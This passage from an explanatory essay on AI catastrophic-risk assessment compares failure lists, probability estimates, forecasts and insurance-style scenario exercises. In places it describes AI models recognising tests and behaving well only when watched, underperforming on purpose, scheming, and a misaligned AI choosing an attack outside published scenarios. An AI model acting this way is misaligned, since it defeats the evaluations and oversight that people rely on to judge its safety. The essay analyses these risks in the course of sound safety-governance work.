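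No current rule requires a developer to show that the probability of a catastrophe is below a stated figure. The European code comes closest, because it requires both a list of scenarios and an estimate, but the estimate can be an adjective instead of a number. SB 53 permits either approach. A developer could satisfy both the code and SB 53 with a careful list of pathways, a set of capability thresholds and a few ratings in words.

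The larger difference is who decides how much risk is acceptable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its own safety goals, and plant owners had to give it estimates to compare with those goals. An AI developer sets its own limit, assesses the risk and judges whether the result is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues thought that regulators should eventually set the limit, but none has yet.

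## What each approach can tell someone deciding on deployment

AI developers, who for now set their own limits on risk, face four main decisions: whether to deploy a model at all, which safeguard to add, which of two options is safer, and when to withdraw a model that people already use. Both approaches have a mixed record:

| Case | What people listed | What they estimated | What they missed or got wrong |
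|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study | Accident sequences at two plants | One core melt in 20,000 reactor-years | Stated range too narrow; tsunamis dismissed |
| Palo Verde generators | Remaining power sources | 0.3 in a million added per year | A breakdown that took far longer than 10 days to repair |
| Davis-Besse | Cracked nozzles | About 5 in a million for seven weeks | A badly corroded reactor lid |
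| Nimrod | Fire in the dry bay | "Improbable" | Fuel overflow; missing fire protection |
| AISI cyber template | Attackers, methods and targets | Nothing | AI that attacks without a human attacker |
| DeepMind scheming case | Two skills a scheming model needs | Nothing | Pathways that need neither skill |
| SaferAI ransomware model | Nine steps of one attack | $103 million a year | Unlisted routes |
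| Anthropic risk reports | Pathways and safeguards | "Very low", later "low" | Contractors whom the filters did not cover |

At Davis-Besse, on the Nimrod and at Anthropic, people were wrong about the state of the system. Someone could have found this out by inspecting the lid, the dry bay or the filter settings. Listing possible failures or estimating probabilities more carefully from the same false information would not have helped.

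### Whether to deploy at all

The decision to deploy a system depends on its total risk, which neither approach measures well. Estimating probabilities gives a total that a list of possible failures lacks, but testing can rarely confirm that the probability of a catastrophe is as low as it needs to be.

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

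(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If 300 trials produce no failures, they put the failure rate below about one in 100, and 3,000 put it below about one in 1,000. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so the developer needs nearly five million trials.

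Real use produces trials much faster than testing does. A model that handles 100 million conversations a day gets through three million in about 45 minutes. This is a good reason to release a model in stages, starting with a small share of users. But the evidence arrives only after the model is public, and it is useful only if someone would notice a failure. At that volume, a failure rate of one in a million would mean 100 failures a day.

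The rule also assumes that the trials represent real use. Attackers undermine this assumption by searching for requests that work. If one request in a million gets past a model's safeguards, a program that sends a million varied requests has a 63% chance of finding at least one, which the attacker can then reuse and share.

A model that recognises tests undermines the assumption more seriously. Google recorded several cases in which Gemini 3 Pro realised that it was in an artificial environment. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does. Three million clean trials then count as only 300,000, and the limit rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. If the model recognises every test, no number of trials sets a limit. The developer can't easily correct for this, because a model may recognise a test without showing it in its output. Touzet and colleagues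 expect risk estimates to become less reliable if models routinely underperform on purpose.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

An estimate lower than testing can confirm has to rest on an argument, and the argument may be flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report's figure for the probability of a disaster holds only if its argument is sound. The full probability is a sum:

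P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

P(sound) is what Barrett and colleagues call argument confidence. Suppose a developer estimates the risk at one in a million, there is a 2% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. Then:

(0.98 × 0.000001) + (0.02 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0002, or about 1 in 5,000

The total is 200 times the developer's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Lowering the estimate from one in a million to one in a billion would therefore barely change the total, while halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve it.

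A 2% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so this is a lower limit on the share that are flawed. Hospital staff make errors in about 1–2% of drug doses, even though patients' lives depend on getting them right. The physicists who designed the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

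A close parallel to an AI safety case is the safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that the collider could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. An analysis central to the report put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk.

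The argument did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural bombardment by cosmic rays. But people can only observe a planet that has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed the flaw. Their corrected limit on the risk was even lower, below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the formula needs a separate figure for the risk if the argument is flawed.

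Ord and colleagues agree that, with ordinary risks, a flaw in an estimate can just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. But when the estimate is one in a million, the true risk can be at most one in a million lower, while it could be much higher.

Adding a second, independent argument is one answer to another objection, that nobody could ever approve anything because every argument might be flawed. If each argument has a 2% chance of a flaw, both are flawed only 0.04% of the time, and the risk in the example falls from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 200,000. For an AI model, one argument might be that it lacks a dangerous skill, and the other that it couldn't get out of its isolated environment even if it had the skill. The gain disappears if both arguments depend on the same tests.

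The hardest input to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. In the example, changing it from 1% to 1 in 10,000 reduces the total risk to about 1 in 330,000, while changing it to 10% raises the total to about 1 in 500. A value of 1 in 10,000 might suit a weak model, which could do little damage even if its developer were wrong about it, and 10% might suit a very capable one. Capability thresholds are useful partly because a company that adds safeguards when a model becomes more skilled is responding, roughly, to how bad a mistake would be.

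A failure list has the same residual risk, but no place to record it. Suppose a developer answers every entry so well that no listed pathway could lead to harm. The first term of the formula is then zero, but the second is still 0.02 × 0.01, or 1 in 5,000, which a reader can't see from the answered entries. A longer list can also increase the chance of a mistake. If each of 20 answers has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 18%, not counting anything the list leaves out.

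### How far forecasts of catastrophe differ

Someone who distrusts both tests and arguments could ask forecasters instead. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares answers from an expert panel and four leading AI models on whether AI would cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's people. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

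| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Four AI models (median) | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Concerned group | | | 20% |
| Sceptical group | | | 0.12% |

The concerned group's figure is about 170 times the sceptical group's. The AI models' forecasts for 2050 also differed, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute notes that an AI model matched the best human forecasters on its benchmark in July 2026. That is some reason to take the models seriously, but a benchmark can score only questions whose answers are known, so it can't yet score forecasts for 2050.

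Some of the spread in estimates comes from different definitions of a catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more for each of 18 of the 24 kinds of risk, over 30 times the panel's 0.3%. But MIT counts $100 billion in damage, or harms such as the collapse of democratic norms, as a catastrophe even if nobody dies. A reader could easily miss this in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), which summarised one result as a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions".

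The panel's own answers vary just as much when the event changes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, which is 31 times the panel's figure for the larger catastrophe. MIT also reported averages, while the panel's figures are medians, and a few very high answers can raise an average a lot. If nine people say 1% and one says 50%, the median is 1% and the average is 5.9%.

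The forecasts of 20% and 0.12% give a decision-maker no basis for preferring one way of averaging them over another. Their ordinary average is about 10%. Multiplying them and taking the square root, as the Reactor Safety Study did with control rods, gives 1.5%.

Finding the probability at which the decision would change is more useful than agreeing on an exact estimate. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and halves the risk of a $100 billion disaster. It pays for itself if the yearly probability of the disaster is above 1 in 5,000. Two people who put that probability at 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 can therefore agree to buy the safeguard. They would need to settle their disagreement only if one estimate were above 1 in 5,000 and the other below it.

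By this test, even low forecasts justify a good deal of spending on safety. A 0.3% chance of losing a tenth of the world's population means roughly 2.5 million expected deaths. But the forecasts cover all AI over many years, so anyone using them to decide whether to release a particular model would also have to judge how much that release adds to the risk. The institute's comparisons between scenarios are slightly more useful for this decision. The median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, but the difference still covers the whole industry.

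Forecasters who disagree can also look for evidence that would narrow their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues had their two groups search for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds the most. Moving someone from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence about 200 times as likely if the concerned group is right as if the sceptics are. No ordinary test result is that decisive, so companies will probably have to decide on deployment while forecasters still disagree.

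### Which safeguard to add

Listing possible failures is a good way to discover that a safeguard is missing, or that one fault could disable several. The setting that switched off both Anthropic's filters and its recording of conversations is an example of such a fault. But a company can't fix everything at once, and a list without likelihoods doesn't show which problems to fix first.

Suppose a list has two entries. In one, a model helps criminals steal customer data, which costs $1 billion. In the other, it helps someone bring down a power grid, which costs $100 billion. If the theft has a 1 in 10 chance per year and the grid failure 1 in 10,000, the expected yearly loss is $100 million from the theft and $10 million from the grid failure, even though the grid failure is worse when it happens. Halving the expected loss from theft saves $50 million a year, while halving the expected loss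 from grid failure saves $5 million. A company might still protect the grid first, because a single disaster can do damage that can't be measured in money, but it should know that this choice gives up $45 million a year in expected savings.

These estimates can be rough, because the ranking changes only if the grid figure is too low by more than a factor of ten relative to the theft figure. If the two expected losses were $12 million and $10 million, a much smaller error could reverse the order, but then choosing wrongly would matter less.

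In a chain of steps like SaferAI's ransomware model, the total is a product, so halving any step's chance of success halves the total. This is true whether the step succeeds 90% or 50% of the time. The company should therefore look for the step it can make harder most cheaply, which it can do without knowing how many gangs there are.

Likelihoods also help a company decide when to stop adding safeguards. Many safety engineers follow a principle called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), under which they keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. To apply it, they need at least an order-of-magnitude estimate of that benefit. With only a list of possible failures, a team tends to stop when reviewers have no more objections or the company loses patience.

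### Which of two options is safer

A list of possible failures can sometimes settle a deployment decision without any numbers. If a company could release a model either to everyone or only to vetted customers, with the same safeguards, the restricted release is safer against misuse whatever the probabilities are. This is because fewer people could misuse the model. The decision is harder when each option is better in some respect, for example if the vetted customers would get a version with weaker filters.

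An estimate then helps. It is more trustworthy for comparing two options than for giving a total, because errors that affect both options equally mostly cancel out, as they did at Palo Verde.

Two AI models may differ too much for the errors in their risk estimates to cancel. Suppose a developer puts the risk of disaster at two in a million for an old model and one in a million for its replacement. The old model is weak and well understood, so there is a 1% chance that the argument about it is flawed and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if so. For the new model, these figures are 2% and 1%, as before. Including the chance of a flawed argument, the total risk is about three in a million for the old model and 200 in a million for the new one. The new model is nearly 70 times as dangerous, even though the developer estimated its risk at half that of the old one. A comparison therefore has to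 account for how well people understand each model.

### When to withdraw a model

A list of assumptions is particularly useful because it lets the developer write down before release which discoveries would invalidate the safety case. OpenAI's pause rule for training runs works this way. However, trivial failures trigger the rule as well as serious ones, so people under pressure may start to make exceptions.

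An estimate could help analysts judge whether an incident was bad luck or a sign of a flawed safety argument, but only if they allow for the argument being wrong. Suppose a developer expects one serious incident in 1,000 years and is 90% confident in the argument behind that figure. If the argument is wrong, the developer expects about one incident a year. An incident then happens in the first month. The chance of that was about 1 in 12,000 if the argument was sound and about 8% if it was flawed. Given the developer's initial 90% confidence, the argument is now 99% likely to be flawed. A team that kept using its original figure would attribute the incident to bad luck and carry on.

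A month without an incident is much weaker evidence than a month with one, because it was almost certain if the argument was sound and still 92% likely if the argument was flawed. Developers therefore shouldn't wait for many incidents before they act, or treat a short period without incidents as proof of safety.

The decision may fall to a government rather than the developer. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models already on the market. Shortly before that, the median expert on the institute's panel had given a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Open-weight models can't be withdrawn after release, so the decision to deploy them is final.

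### Combining fixed requirements with estimates

Touzet and colleagues compared five industries in December 2025 and found that all of them combine fixed safety requirements with probabilities. The balance varies:

- **Nuclear power:** Plants must withstand a set list of accidents, and analysts also estimate the overall risk.
- **Aviation:** An aircraft must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. Analysts rate other hazards by likelihood and severity.
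- **Finance:** Banks estimate, for example, the loss they should exceed on no more than 5% of days. Regulators also make them show that they could survive a severe recession.
- **Cybersecurity:** A widely used scoring system rates how serious a software flaw is, largely ignoring how likely anyone is to exploit it. Insurers want estimates in money.
- **Submarines:** The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme certifies a submarine only on evidence that someone can verify. It doesn't accept probability estimates for certification, because nobody can verify them.

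They recommend the same mixture for AI. They argue that the probability of the most severe harms "must" be zero, and that developers should have to prove it. They accept that nobody can prove this for current models, which have no separately designed parts and can find ways around rules. They therefore call for research into provably safe AI.

The comparison supports a mixture of the two approaches, but these industries don't demand zero risk. A twin-engine aircraft must be able to climb on one engine, however rare the manufacturer calculates engine failures to be, but it can still lose both. A mathematical proof would also rest on assumptions, and if there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of them was false, the second term in Ord and colleagues' formula would still apply. The review also can't show that the mixture made these industries safer, because they have had decades of accidents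 to learn from.

Developers could apply SUBSAFE's approach now to the system around a model, where they can verify facts, even though they can't prove much about the model itself. For example, a rule could require evidence that the filters run on every route to the model, that test environments have no internet connection, and that staff have practised shutting the model down. A developer without that evidence could not deploy, however low its estimate of the risk. Rules like these would have addressed the gap in Anthropic's filters and the tests that reached the real internet. They would do little about a danger inside the model that nobody has thought to check for.

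Touzet and colleagues also outline a system in which developers would model the risk, independent experts would audit the model, and regulators would compare the result with a limit set in advance. The company would no longer choose the limit. But when the top of an estimated range is about 200 times the bottom, as in SaferAI's ransomware estimate, the limit may well fall inside the range. The regulator would then need other tests to decide, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does.

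### Writing scenarios and pricing them separately

Fixed requirements and estimates both depend on someone thinking of the danger. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to keep extending the list of dangers. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those nobody has imagined. They aim to move events from the last group into the second before they happen.

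Their model is an exercise the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. One scenario describes a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. It specifies 100 pounds of explosive, the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. Insurers then estimate what they would have to pay for damaged property, lost business and injured workers, even though no such attack has happened.

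For AI, the process would repeat these steps:

1. An agency writes one detailed scenario of an AI catastrophe.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely it is and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for events that have really happened.
4. The agency combines everything into a new estimate of the total risk.
5. It publishes the scenario and the estimate.
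6. It writes another scenario, and the cycle starts again.

Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers separate from the underwriters so that the probability assigned to a story doesn't depend on how frightening it is. The underwriters can read a story about the end of the world and judge it extremely unlikely.

They also work out how much an analyst who skips the exercise would underestimate the yearly loss from a scenario:

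shortfall = (1 − π) × λ × ξ

Here λ is how often the event happens per year, ξ is the average loss when it does, and π is the chance that the analyst would have thought of it anyway. For a $50 billion event with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, λ × ξ is $5 million. If π is 30%, the average shortfall is 70% of that, or $3.5 million a year. This assumes that the underwriters' estimates are right on average. If they share a bias, the exercise adds that bias to the total.

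The scenario method is more convincing for losses than for probabilities. An insurer can look up which buildings stand near a street corner. But the chance of a particular radioactive bomb exploding there at a particular time is practically zero, so an underwriter has to price a wider class of events, such as any radioactive bomb in any American city. Two underwriters may choose different classes and reach very different estimates. If the classes overlap, adding up the scenarios counts some risks twice, and if they are too narrow, the total is far too low.

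Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their model treats disasters as independent, but they may come in clusters, for example after someone discovers a new method of attack. Scenario writers may favour dramatic or familiar stories. Some dangers will remain unimagined, and people who have put numbers on a hundred scenarios may forget this. A misaligned AI might also read the published scenarios and choose something that isn't among them, so the agency might have to keep some secret, which would make its work harder to check. Carpenter and colleagues also warn against adopting the strictest possible rule just because someone has imagined the end of the world.

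Detailed scenarios help people choose safeguards, even if the probabilities assigned to them are wrong. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it on the New York subway. Someone could intervene at each step, for instance by monitoring suspicious requests to the AI or checking laboratories for the ingredients.

In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) has since called on the US government to run the exercise for the most severe AI risks. If it does, people could test how complete the scenarios are by comparing them with later incidents. If seven of the next ten serious incidents resembled a scenario published beforehand, about 30% of incidents would fall outside the list, although with only ten incidents the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. An analyst could use the 30% to estimate Kaplan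 and Garrick's line for "other" scenarios, at least for incidents of that size. Applying the same share to catastrophes would still be a guess.
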